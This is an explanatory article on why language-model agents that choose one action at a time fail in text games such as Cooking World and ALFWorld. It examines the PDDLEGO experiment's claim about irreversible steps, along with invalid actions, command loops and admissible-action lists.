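# Why Language Models That Choose Actions One at a Time Fail in Text Games with Irreversible Steps

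## Text games and agents that choose one action at a time

A text game is a computer game that describes its world in words and takes typed commands. The genre became popular in the early 1980s with Infocom's *Zork*. Researchers now use these games to test language models (programs that produce text by predicting how it continues) because the games are played entirely in ordinary language but still require memory and planning.

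The easiest way to have a language model play a text game is to give it the exchange so far and send its reply to the game as the next command. These agents do well in some games and fail almost completely in others. *PDDLEGO* (Zhang, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo this way on two games. The model found a hidden coin in 94% of attempts but completed an easy cooking task in only 4%. A player can retrace every move in the coin game, whereas one wrong cut in the cooking game ruins an ingredient and therefore the meal. This difference suggests that irreversible steps cause the failures, but agents also lose games by issuing commands the game rejects, losing track of where things are and running out of turns, which are other possible explanations.

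### States, commands and observations

In a simple text game, the task might be to slice a carrot. The player starts in a kitchen with a closed fridge and a knife on the counter. The player types `open fridge`, and the game prints that the fridge contains a carrot. The player then types `slice carrot`. The game prints "You are not holding the carrot", and nothing in the kitchen changes. After `take carrot` and `take knife`, the same command succeeds.

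The *state* of this game is all the facts that hold at a given moment, including those the player hasn't seen, such as the carrot being in the fridge before anyone opens it. An *observation* is the text the game prints, and an *action* is a command the player enters. The *goal* is a condition on the state, here that the carrot is sliced. The *step budget* is the maximum number of actions before the attempt counts as a failure. Rejected commands usually count toward this budget. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include invalid moves in their step counts, but *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives its agents a retry budget for invalid actions.

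Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, the paper that introduced a widely used generator of text games, treat such a game as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the game got there. "Partially observable" means that the player sees observations and never the state itself. Their definition uses probabilities, since some games involve chance, but the games that TextWorld generates are deterministic, and ordinary functions suffice for those. Write *s*ₜ for the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the action and *o*ₜ for the observation. Then

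- *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *T* is the transition function, the rules of the game;
- *o*ₜ₊₁ = *O*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ), where *O* selects what the game prints;
- the agent succeeds if it reaches a state in the goal set *G* within *H* actions, *H* being the step budget.

Every action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the game will carry it out. If they all hold in *s*, then *T*(*s*, *a*) is *s* with the action's effects applied. If any of them fails, or if the game cannot parse the command, the state stays the same, so *T*(*s*, *a*) = *s*. A game with a running clock can be an exception, since time may pass during a failed attempt. An invalid action therefore wastes a step but does not itself damage anything.

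Only actions that the game accepts can make it unwinnable. In TextWorld's rules, opening a container replaces the fact that it is closed with the fact that it is open, and closing it reverses the change. Eating a piece of food replaces the fact that the player holds it with the fact that it is eaten, and no basic rule reverses this, so eating is irreversible. Whether it also loses the game depends on the goal. Eating a spare apple is harmless, but eating the only apple when a recipe calls for one leads to a dead state, from which no sequence of actions reaches *G*.

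Partial observability adds another difficulty, because different states can produce the same text. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest. The room's description is the same whether or not the player picked up a blue key ten turns earlier, but the right next command depends on whether they did. An agent that responds only to the latest observation cannot tell the two situations apart.

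### The direct agent

For that reason the agents in question work from the history, *h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ). A *direct agent* is a function π from the history to the next action:

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ)

Here π is a language model together with its prompt. Models often sample their output, in which case π gives a probability for each action. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses essentially this definition. The definition includes no separate program to store a map or a list of facts, or to check a command against the rules before the game executes it. The model therefore has to work out the current state from the text again at every step, and the text grows. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the complete history on every turn, and the input can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

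Direct agents differ in how much help they get. In *TALES*, a benchmark that combines several families of text games, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ask for a single short phrase per turn and give the model little help beyond the advice to try `help` when stuck. Zhang and colleagues gave their direct agent, Action-gen, an *admissible-action list* of the commands the game would accept at that moment, and the agent picked one. For example, `dice carrot` would appear on such a list only while the player held both a carrot and a knife. Jansen and Côté (2022), in *TEXTWORLDEXPRESS*, call this a "valid-action handicap", meaning an aid to the agent, and Cui and colleagues withhold it as privileged information. The list spares the agent from guessing at wording and preconditions, but it does not distinguish useful commands from ruinous ones, since the game would accept both.

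A direct agent can still think before it acts. In the ReAct pattern, which Yao and colleagues introduced, the model may first write a *thought*, for instance that it now has the carrot and needs to find a knife next. Formally, they enlarge the set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text. An element of *L* never reaches the game, so it changes no state and brings back no observation, but it joins the history and so influences later choices. In their comparison on household tasks, using the best prompt of each kind, the agent that wrote thoughts succeeded in 71% of games and the agent that only acted in 45%. Without thoughts, the model tended to split the goal into the wrong parts or lose track of the state.

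Many later agents reason in a similar way. Phan and colleagues ask for brief reasoning followed by one command, and recent models often produce long private reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may well contain a plan, but the agent still counts as direct because the model can depart from the plan when it chooses its next command, and no other program has tested whether the planned steps would work. The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests, since a model that reasons at length before each command may do internally much of what a planner does. This is one reason results for a direct agent from 2023 may not apply to one from 2026.

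### Writing a plan first, or leaving it to a solver

A model can instead turn the first observation and the goal into a complete list of commands before it acts. This works when the opening text contains everything relevant. In the carrot game it does not, so the model would have to guess that the carrot is in the fridge. Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, point out that under partial observability no agent can make a complete plan until it has explored enough. A planning agent therefore plans as far as its observations allow, acts, and plans again. The term "LLM-as-planner" can mislead, because Gong and colleagues use it for any language model that produces the actions itself, and their baseline of that name generates one action at a time.

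A *formalizer* divides the work differently. The language model translates the observations into a formal description, and a *solver*, a conventional search program, looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A *domain file* defines the actions. A *problem file* lists the objects, the facts that hold now and the goal. Slicing, in a simplified version of the definition that Zhang and colleagues wrote for their cooking game, looks like this:

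```
(:action slice :parameters (?food ?knife)
  :precondition (and (have ?food) (have ?knife)) :effect (sliced ?food))
```

Names with a question mark stand for any object. To slice a food, the player must have it and the knife, and afterwards the food is sliced. Effects can also delete facts. For example, moving from the kitchen to the corridor removes the fact that the player is in the kitchen and adds the fact that the player is in the corridor. A solver can combine the slice action with similar ones for opening and taking. If the problem file puts the carrot in a closed fridge, the solver can work out that the player must open the fridge, take the carrot, take the knife and then slice the carrot.

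The definition does not record that a sliced carrot can no longer be used in a recipe that calls for a diced one. The solver's plan still avoids the wrong cut, because that cut does not help reach the goal. The plan is correct for the game as the files describe it. If the model has left out a door or put the carrot in the wrong room, the solver will find no plan, or one that fails in the game.

PDDL solvers require a complete description of the environment, which a player who has explored only part of a house cannot give. When the solver finds no plan for the final goal, the system built by Zhang and colleagues substitutes a nearer sub-goal, such as entering a room the player has not yet visited. It then adds the new observations to the problem file and runs the solver again. Their model writes only the problem file, and a person prepares the domain file. In the later system of Gong and colleagues,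 the model writes both files from little more than the names and parameters of the actions, and revises them when the solver or the game returns an error.

### The games

In *Coin Collector*, the player must find and pick up one coin in a set of connected rooms, some behind closed doors. In *Cooking World*, the player follows a recipe by gathering ingredients from rooms and containers, cutting and heating them as directed, then preparing and eating the meal. Both games exist in TextWorld and in TextWorldExpress, a rewrite by Jansen and Côté that runs roughly a thousand times faster. One tradeoff for that speed is a stricter parser. TextWorld can match a command to a similar phrase that it recognizes, while TextWorldExpress needs the exact form. Zhang and colleagues used TextWorldExpress for both games.

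Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built *ALFWorld* on TextWorld. Its tasks are household chores such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge. The rules of each game are written in PDDL, so the simulator already contains the description a formalizer tries to reconstruct. *ScienceWorld* sets elementary-school experiments, such as melting a metal or growing a plant, in a fixed house of ten rooms. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), who created it, observed that the models of the time could easily state the conductivity of a known material but struggled to explain how they would measure the conductivity of an unknown one.

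Software generates or simulates all of these worlds from a limited set of rules. *Jericho* instead gives agents access to games that people wrote for human players, including *Zork*. Cui and colleagues use 54 of these games. A player can finish some in 17 steps, but others take more than 500. *TextQuests* consists of 25 Infocom games, which can take a human player over 30 hours, and allows the agent 500 steps in each.

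The table gives the properties of each family as Cui and colleagues report them. An error message counts as informative if it gives specific details of why an action failed. The step counts are averages over known solutions. A dash means that Cui and colleagues describe no in-game way to reset.

| Family | Games in TALES | Steps in a known solution | Dead states | Informative error messages | Reset by the player |
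|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld (Cooking World) | 10 | 13.7 | Yes | Yes | – |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | Yes | Yes | – |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | No | No | – |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on command |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | Yes | Yes | Undo and restore blocked in the 500-step runs |

Each entry describes a family of games. TextWorldExpress, for example, includes Cooking World, where one wrong cut loses the game, and Coin Collector, where the player only opens doors, walks around and picks up a coin, so the worst that can happen is running out of steps. ALFWorld is the only family without dead states, and part of the reason may be that Shridhar and colleagues left out the slicing tasks of the visual benchmark they adapted. It also gives the least helpful feedback on mistakes, because a failed command returns "Nothing happens" whether the agent misspelled an object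 or forgot to pick it up. Comparing ALFWorld with Cooking World therefore varies both the chance of an irreversible mistake and the quality of the feedback.

A dead state does less harm when the agent can reset the game. A ScienceWorld player who has spoiled an experiment can start over if enough steps remain and the player notices the damage. TextQuests saves the game at every step and lets the agent return to any earlier point in the session, as human players do with saved games. Phan and colleagues found that models played notably better with this option.

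## The Coin Collector and Cooking World experiment

The claim that direct agents fail where steps are irreversible comes from a study of PDDLEGO, a method in which a language model writes PDDL while it explores. Zhang and colleagues presented it at a conference on computational semantics in June 2024, using a direct agent called Action-gen as the baseline. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in versions from November 2023, so the results describe direct agents of that time.

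### Games and methods

For Coin Collector, Zhang and colleagues used the largest map that TextWorldExpress can generate, a house of 11 rooms, and allowed 50 steps. Cooking World had an easy setting with 2 rooms, 2 ingredients and a limit of 20 steps, and a hard setting with 5 rooms, 5 ingredients and a limit of 50 steps. A number called a seed fixes the layout of each game, and they ran every method on the same seeds. They used 10 seeds for development and another 50 for testing.

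Zhang and colleagues gave the direct agent a prose description of the game, meant to be detailed enough for a human player to learn to succeed. For Cooking World, they explained that a stove fries, an oven roasts, and a toaster or barbecue grills. They also warned that failing to process the ingredients as the recipe specified would lose the game.

For the formalizer, write *D* for the hand-written domain file, *M* for the language model, *o*₁ for the first observation and *G* for the goal or sub-goal. The first problem file *P*₁ and the plan are then

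*P*₁ = {*M*(*o*₁), *G*}, plan = solver(*D*, *P*₁)

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of updating the problem file after new observations. In PDDL-gen, the model rewrote the whole file each time and often introduced errors, such as dropping a connection between two rooms, mentioning a room it had not declared or leaving out a parenthesis. In PDDL-edit, the model wrote only the changes Δ₂, and an ordinary program applied them to the previous file, so that *P*₂ = *P*₁ + Δ₂. For example, on seeing a closed door to the south of the kitchen, the model would add a placeholder room called `loc1` and record that it lies south of the kitchen and that the door is closed. Once the player had gone through the door, the model would replace the placeholder with the room's name.

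### Success rates

The table gives the share of the 50 test games that each method won.

| Game | Random choice | GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | GPT-3.5 Turbo, PDDL-gen | GPT-3.5 Turbo, PDDL-edit | GPT-4 Turbo, direct | GPT-4 Turbo, PDDL-gen | GPT-4 Turbo, PDDL-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector | 4% | 68% | 26% | 28% | 94% | 58% | 78% |
| Cooking World, easy | 0% | 0% | 70% | 68% | 4% | 94% | 98% |
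| Cooking World, hard | 0% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 16% | 46% |

With both models, the direct agent won more often in Coin Collector and the formalizers won more often in Cooking World. GPT-4 Turbo's results on the ten development games were similar. The direct agent won 90%, 10% and 0% of them in the three settings, and PDDL-edit won 80%, 100% and 50%.

The 4% in the easy cooking game stands for 2 wins in 50. An exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson method) runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. The upper limit is the success rate *p* at which two or fewer wins would have a probability of only 2.5%:

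(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ + 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹ + 1225*p*²(1 − *p*)⁴⁸ = 0.025

The lower limit is the rate at which two or more wins would be just as unlikely. For 0 wins in 50, the interval extends to 7.1%, so these data don't establish whether the direct agent did better in the easy setting than in the hard one. The gap between its 2 wins and PDDL-edit's 49 is far too large to be due to chance.

The direct agent's lead in Coin Collector is less secure. It won 47 of 50 games, and PDDL-edit won 39. Since the direct agent lost only 3 games, PDDL-edit won at most 3 that the direct agent lost, and the direct agent won between 8 and 11 that PDDL-edit lost. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be between 0.8% and 5.7%, depending on how many games both lost. The lead is probably real, but 50 games are too few to be sure.

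### Steps to success

When PDDL-edit did find the coin, it needed fewer steps than the direct agent. With GPT-4 Turbo, it averaged 7.8 steps, 43% fewer than the direct agent's 13.6. The direct agent averaged 3.3 invalid steps, such as trying to walk through a closed door, while PDDL-edit averaged 0.2. Subtracting these leaves 10.3 valid steps for the direct agent and 7.6 for PDDL-edit. Invalid steps therefore account for slightly more than half of the difference, and longer routes account for the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the direct agent issued invalid commands when its prompt listed the valid ones.

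These averages include only the games each method won, and the two methods won different numbers. PDDL-edit often had trouble with loops in the map, where a newly opened door led back to a room the player had already visited. If maps with loops also take longer to search, PDDL-edit's average leaves out slow games that the direct agent's average includes. Counting every lost game as 50 steps reverses the order, giving 15.8 steps for the direct agent and 17.1 for PDDL-edit. This count is harsh, because a formalizer can fail long before its steps run out, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the lost games.

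Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem for the development games by comparing the agents game by game. They ran each of the ten games five times. PDDL-edit completed eight, and in seven of those it averaged no more steps than the direct agent. PDDL-edit therefore seems to save steps in games it can solve.

### The argument from irrevocable mistakes

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the direct agent's collapse in Cooking World. One is the number of choices. Coin Collector needs only two types of action, moving and opening doors, each in four directions. Cooking World adds eight more types, which the player can apply to many different objects. The other explanation concerns irreversibility, and its steps are as follows:

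1. In Cooking World, some mistakes in processing an ingredient are irrevocable and lose the game.
2. An agent that chooses actions on the fly is more likely to make such mistakes than one that follows a solver's plan.
3. Therefore direct agents fail at the task.

Some mistakes in Jansen and Côté's simulator can't be undone, since a single wrong cut makes the task fail.

The premise about choosing on the fly is plausible, because a solver includes an action only if it helps reach the goal. But the domain file does not quite support Zhang and colleagues' claim that their method ensures a correct plan for processing the ingredients once the system has gathered them and found the appliances. One of their examples of a fatal mistake is roasting an ingredient before chopping it, yet the file lets the player heat any ingredient they hold in a room with the right appliance, even if they have not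 cut it. A plan to grill a potato and then chop it would be correct under the file's rules. In the one complete game that the paper prints, the system did cut the potato first.

The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often either method made a processing mistake. They report only whether each game ended in success. The conclusion holds only if irreversible mistakes caused most of the direct agent's losses, but an agent can also lose by running out of steps, and they don't report how many losses were of each kind. They could have counted these easily, because TextWorldExpress automatically detects a failed task and reports it to the program running the agent.

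### How much irrevocable mistakes could explain

Rough arithmetic suggests what the missing count might show. Jansen and Côté print the 12-command solution to a cooking game with three rooms and two ingredients. Three of the commands process an ingredient: dicing a potato, frying the potato and roasting a pepper. If games in the easy setting also had three such steps, each step went wrong independently with the same probability, and nothing else caused a loss, then each step would have to go wrong 66% of the time for the agent to win only 4% of games, since 0.34³ ≈ 0.04. Even at the upper end of the win rate's confidence interval, each step would have to go wrong 48% of the time.

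That is a very high error rate for following a written recipe, especially when the prompt includes a warning about the consequences, so independent slips probably don't explain all of it. A systematic mistake could explain it, for example if the model regularly heated food before cutting it or started cooking before reading the recipe. Such a habit would ruin most games, and the argument from irrevocable mistakes would then be right.

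The main alternative explanation is that the agent ran out of steps, which is more plausible in the hard setting. In the printed hard game, PDDL-edit with GPT-4 Turbo won in 37 of the 50 allowed steps, after opening eight containers, seven of them empty, and walking through all five rooms. In Coin Collector, about a quarter of the direct agent's commands were invalid (3.3 of 13.6). At that rate, a 37-command solution would take about 49 steps, leaving almost no room for a wrong turn. In the easy setting, a 12-command solution would take about 16 of the 20 steps. The rate may well differ between the two games, so these figures show only that the step limit was tight in the hard setting and somewhat looser in the easy one.

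The formalizer's losses also suggest that the hard setting is difficult for reasons unrelated to irreversibility. PDDL-edit with GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% in the easy setting to 46% in the hard one. Zhang and colleagues attribute their method's failures to mismatches between what the game printed and what the problem file contained, such as a missing connection between rooms. The formalizer therefore lost many games because it failed to keep track of a larger house. A direct agent must track the same house, so some of its losses in the hard setting probably have the same cause.

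### Differences between the games

The contrast between the two games fits the argument, but they differ in more than whether the player can retrace a move. Cooking World requires a series of dependent steps involving several objects, and its easy setting allowed 20 steps, compared with 50 in Coin Collector. An agent that chose actions at random found the coin in 2 of the 50 test games but never completed a meal.

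A fairer test would change only the irreversibility. For example, a modified Cooking World could replace spoiled ingredients with fresh ones while keeping the recipes, rooms and step budget the same. If the direct agent then won most games, irreversibility would have been the cause of its failures in the original game.

Difficulty settings also matter, as *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) found by running direct agents on larger versions of both games. Its Coin Collector had 40 rooms, and the shortest route to the coin took 20 steps. Its cooking game had 13 rooms and up to 5 ingredients. Coin Collector was by far the hardest of the three text games tested. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4 Turbo, found the coin in only 1 of 20 attempts, even though the game has no irreversible steps.

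Two features of the test made Coin Collector look harder than Cooking World. The agents could see only the last 16 observations, fewer than the steps on the shortest route, so they could not remember their whole path. Cooking World also gave partial credit for progress, which is hardly possible in a search for a single coin. Still, the result shows that a low score alone is not evidence of irreversible mistakes.

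### Differences between the methods

Zhang and colleagues gave the two methods different kinds of help in Cooking World.

| | Direct agent | PDDL-edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Prose description in the prompt | Hand-written domain file |
| Strategy | The model decides what to do next | Hand-written sub-goals: prepare the meal; if that is impossible, pick up an ingredient; if that is impossible, enter a new room |
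| Picking up ingredients | The model must choose each command | The program picks up every ingredient it finds |
| Containers | The model decides which to open | A separate call to the model identifies closed containers and their contents |
| Errors | An invalid command uses up a step | The model may retry up to five times when the solver finds no plan |
| Input at each step | The full history | The latest observation and the current problem file |

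According to Zhang and colleagues, the direct agent's prompt contained as much information as the domain file. The more important difference is how much of the work each model had to do. The domain file printed in the paper defines moving, opening doors, cutting and heating, but not picking things up, opening containers, preparing the meal or eating it. In the winning game printed there, 18 of the 37 commands have no counterpart in the file, so the solver cannot have planned them. Other parts of the system, some of them hand-coded, supplied those commands.

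The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that this help made a large difference. The weaker model won about 70% of the easy cooking games as a formalizer, while GPT-4 Turbo won 4% as a direct agent. In Coin Collector, where there was less to automate, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse as a formalizer than as a direct agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-written parts make the method harder to apply to new games, and that the method ran about five times slower than the direct agent.

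The experiment introduced the solver and the hand-written help together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap between 98% and 4%. Giving the direct agent the same automatic pick-up and list of sub-goals would have helped isolate the solver's effect.

### The missing baseline

Zhang and colleagues also concede that they could have used a stronger direct agent, such as one that writes out a plan before it acts. Without that baseline, the experiment cannot show whether the direct agent failed because it had no solver or because the researchers did not ask it to think before choosing.

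*AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that come close to the missing baseline. At every turn, a slightly later version of GPT-4 Turbo updated a written plan, explained its reasoning and then picked one command from a list of valid actions. The agents differed only in their memory. One received the full history, others received summaries or retrieved passages, and Ariadne, the paper's own agent, stored facts and past observations in a graph that it updated as it explored. The cooking game had 9 rooms, 3 ingredients and a limit of 60 steps, and any mistake made it impossible to complete.

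Ariadne completed the game. The agent with the full history did not, and no other agent did on its first attempt. One completed it on a second attempt, after reviewing its first failure. Anokhin and colleagues attribute the failures to missing or misused information, and note that remembering the recipe and the cooking instructions was especially important. Written plans and reasoning were therefore not enough for GPT-4 Turbo in a game of this size. Ariadne succeeded with better memory while still choosing its commands one at a time, which counts against the idea that choosing this way is itself what ruins the meal.

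The evidence has limits. Anokhin and colleagues averaged the best three of five runs, which favors agents that succeed only some of the time. Ariadne could also travel directly to any room it remembered. In separate, simpler cooking games, the agent with the full history solved the two easiest of four levels. Zhang and colleagues' easy setting had only two rooms and two ingredients, so an agent that planned in writing might have won many of those games too.

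Later direct agents do far better. Cui and colleagues report that several models from 2025 and 2026 reach the maximum score in TextWorld's cooking games while giving one short command per turn.

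## Invalid actions

An invalid action can make the agent lose the game, even though it can't spoil an ingredient. In the PDDLEGO experiment, the direct agent averaged 3.3 invalid actions in the Coin Collector games it won, compared with 0.2 for PDDL-edit. Invalid actions may account for some of the direct agent's losses in Cooking World.

### What counts as an invalid action

Sometimes the game cannot parse a command. In ALFWorld, for example, `go to coffee table 1` fails because the object is called `coffeetable 1`. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports a trained agent making this mistake. Some replies never reach the game's parser because the program that runs the agent finds no command in them. How often parsing fails depends partly on the test program, since some silently repair faulty commands before passing them on.

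Other commands are well formed but fail because a precondition is not met, such as `slice carrot` when the player has no carrot. Rewording the command won't help, because the agent has to do something else first. ScienceWorld returns "No known action matches that input" for an unreadable command, which indicates that the wording is the problem. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." in both cases.

A command can also be valid but useless, such as going back to a cabinet the agent has already searched, and counts of invalid actions don't include these commands. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, recorded every step of a trained agent in ALFWorld. About 98% of its commands met their preconditions, but 31.5% of its moves led to a place it had already visited. Some of those returns were necessary, for instance to deliver an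 object.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for agents that use websites, computers and code, distinguishes hallucinated actions from other wrong actions. A wrong action is any incorrect or suboptimal behavior that leads to an unwanted or failed outcome. It is hallucinated if it results from fabricated or misperceived information and conflicts with the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes. For example, clicking a button that is not on the page is a hallucinated action, but clicking a real button at random because the model does not know the software is a wrong action without being a hallucinated one.

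Whether an action is invalid depends on how the game responds, while whether it is hallucinated depends on why the model chose it. Some actions are both, such as taking a carrot from a fridge that the game has just described as empty. Trying a door to find out whether it is locked may be invalid, but it can be sensible under partial observability. If the model dices a carrot because it misremembers a recipe that says to slice it, the action is hallucinated, but the game accepts it.

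*SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) uses the share of rejected commands as a proxy for hallucinated actions, but a command can also be rejected because the model didn't know what phrasing the game accepts. With two of the three models tested, 22–32% of invalid actions repeated a command that the game had already rejected. These repeats conflict with the history, so they fit the definition of hallucination in *MIRAGE-Bench*. The rest could be hallucinations or phrasing errors, and Jung and Jung leave separating them to future work.

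### How a rejected command loses a game

The most direct effect of an invalid action is to waste a step. If the game rejects each command independently with probability *q*, and a solution needs *n* accepted commands, the agent needs *n*/(1 − *q*) commands on average. It loses if it needs more commands than the step limit allows.

In Cooking World, the easy games allowed 20 steps for a solution of about 12 commands. By a rough estimate, if the agent played perfectly apart from its invalid actions, the game would have to reject about 62% of its commands for it to win only 4% of the time. The agent's rejection rate in Coin Collector was only about a quarter, so invalid actions alone probably don't explain the results in the easy setting. In the hard setting, which allowed 50 steps for a 37-command solution, a rejection rate of 40% would be enough to reduce the chance of winning to about 3%.

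A rejected command does more damage if the agent believes that it worked. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated workplace that had to message two coworkers, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. After messaging Mike, it tried to open the chat with Mark but wrote the click command incorrectly. The screen still showed the chat with Mike, but the agent assumed that it had switched and sent him Mark's information. Similarly, an agent in a kitchen that wrongly believes it has picked up the knife may carry a carrot to another room and try to slice it there, which fails because of an error several turns earlier.

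A rejected command can also start a loop. Since the state has not changed, the same command will fail again in a deterministic game. The history now includes the failed command and the game's reply, and a language model may continue that pattern. A short memory makes this worse. The agents that Chen and Chen tested saw only their last two steps and always chose the most probable output. After a few identical rejections, the prompt is almost the same each time, so such an agent is likely to repeat the command.

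Dupty and colleagues include a transcript of an ALFWorld game in which an agent got stuck this way. The task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine.

1. The agent went to the sink, found it empty, went to the countertop and picked up a mug.
2. With the mug in hand, it went back to the sink.
3. It then issued a command for the place where it was already standing. The game replied "Nothing happens." The agent still held the mug, and `go to fridge 1` would have taken it to the fridge.
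4. The reply gave no reason. From that sentence alone, the agent could not tell whether it had misspelled a name, needed to put the mug down first or had already arrived.
5. It kept issuing the command. Of its 50 steps, 31 ended in "Nothing happens.", and it never cooled the mug.

Another agent made the same first three moves, then went to the fridge, cooled the mug and finished in eight steps. The two agents came from the same base model, and their training differed only in a small penalty.

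### How often agents issue invalid actions

Jung and Jung ran several kinds of agent on 211 ScienceWorld episodes covering 24 task types, with step budgets from 10 to 120. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B, all from 2024. An episode ended early after ten unreadable commands in a row, which limited how much a single loop could add to the count. The table compares an agent that replied with only a command and a ReAct agent, which wrote a thought first.

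| Model | Agent | Invalid actions, overall | First third of episode | Last third of episode | Episodes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Command only | 20.9% | 15.1% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 35.3% | 23.1% | 41.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Command only | 26.6% | 21.8% | 29.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReAct | 31.9% | 22.9% | 35.0% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Command only | 45.5% | 20.4% | 72.2% | 13.3% |
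| Llama-3.1-8B | ReAct | 44.9% | 18.6% | 68.7% | 18.5% |

With both OpenAI models, the agent that reasoned chose invalid actions more often but still won more episodes. With GPT-4o, it won only 12 more episodes in a single run, which could be chance. With GPT-4o-mini, wins nearly doubled, from 44 to 86.

The number of accepted commands supports the same conclusion. Without reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 24.7 actions per episode, of which the game accepted about 19.5. With reasoning, it averaged 22.6, of which the game accepted about 14.6. Jung and Jung conclude that the agents differ in the quality of their actions. Part of the gap arises simply because an episode ends when the agent succeeds, so an agent that wins more often plays fewer steps. A low rate of invalid actions is also weak evidence of skill, because an agent can achieve it by walking around and looking at things.

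In every row, the rate is higher late in the episode than early. For ReflAct, an agent that compares its situation with the goal at every turn, lost episodes alone do not explain the increase. Jung and Jung found that its rate rose from 2.6% to 37.0% in the episodes it won and from 16.3% to 76.8% in those it lost.

In one episode, ReflAct with Llama had to make violet paint within 15 steps. It reached the art studio, found the paints and picked up a cup, but spent its last nine steps on `pour` and `use` commands that the game could not parse, and never mixed any paint. The correct form was `pour wood cup containing blue paint into bowl`. An agent using SGG-ReflAct, Jung and Jung's method, completed the same task in eight steps with no rejected commands. SGG-ReflAct has the model write four sub-goals before it starts and name the current one at each turn. Compared with ReflAct, it cut the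 rate of invalid actions from 43.3% to 29.9% with Llama and from 34.2% to 27.7% with GPT-4o, but made no difference with GPT-4o-mini.

More recent models can get stuck too. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, ran ReAct agents on ALFWorld's standard set of 134 games. The agents using DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept repeating commands that ALFWorld did not recognize, so Li and colleagues give no success rate for either. The agent using Qwen3-235B, an open model like DeepSeek-R1, won 61% of the games.

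Poor planning cannot fully explain those loops. With Gemini, ReAct won 92 of 100 games in Robotouille, a cooking simulator with recipes of up to 63 steps. Other kinds of agent built on Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 won between 75% and 97% of the ALFWorld games. In Jung and Jung's tests, which used a different prompt, ReAct with the older GPT-4o won 81%. The loops probably occur because these models phrase commands differently from the way the game expects. Li and colleagues' result shows that such loops can defeat a capable model, but not how often, because they do not report how many commands were malformed.

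### What agents do after a rejection

Dupty and colleagues measured how often a rejected command was followed by an admissible one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. They subtracted a penalty of one fortieth of the reward for winning whenever an observation repeated an earlier one in the same episode. Because ALFWorld returns the same sentence for every failed precondition, the first rejection in an episode carries no penalty, but each later one does.

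The table covers 128 episodes in houses that the agents had not seen in training. For comparison, Dupty and colleagues ran GiGPO, an established training method, without the penalty.

| Agent | Commands that met their preconditions | Rejections followed by an admissible command | Rejections after the first, per episode | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training, no penalty | 67.8% | 50.8% | 10.12 | 34.4% |
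| Short training, with penalty | 81.9% | 64.2% | 5.09 | 52.3% |
| Full training, GiGPO | 96.7% | 78.1% | 0.38 | 82.8% |
| Full training, with penalty | 97.3% | 64.6% | 0.23 | 94.5% |

After short training without the penalty, about 68% of all commands were admissible, but only 51% of those that followed a rejection were, so rejections came in clusters. Loops would produce this pattern, but so would some games being harder than others.

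The fully trained agents made few invalid actions, so their figures in the third column are uncertain. The 78.1% is based on about 73 rejections and the 64.6% on about 50. The agent with the penalty won more games even though it followed a rejection with an admissible command less often, probably because it had fewer rejections and searched the house more widely. An admissible command is also easy to produce, since looking around the room would count.

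### The admissible-action list

Putting the list of admissible actions in the prompt, the usual remedy for invalid actions, does not fully prevent them. In 2023, ChatGPT had trouble choosing from such a list in *Zork*. Dupty and colleagues included the list in the prompt at every turn, but after short training, about a third of their unpenalized agent's commands were still not on it. This result makes the invalid steps in the PDDLEGO experiment less puzzling, though that experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model.

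Agents can nevertheless come to depend on the list. Chen and Chen tested six agents in ALFWorld. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, and four had been trained further by reinforcement learning with the list in the prompt. Without the list, none of them won a game. One reason was that the list supplies the exact names of objects, such as `coffeetable 1`.

Chen and Chen's main objection is that the list reveals facts about the state. The software builds it from the true state, which the agent is not supposed to see:

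*M*ₜ = {*a* : every precondition of *a* holds in *s*ₜ}

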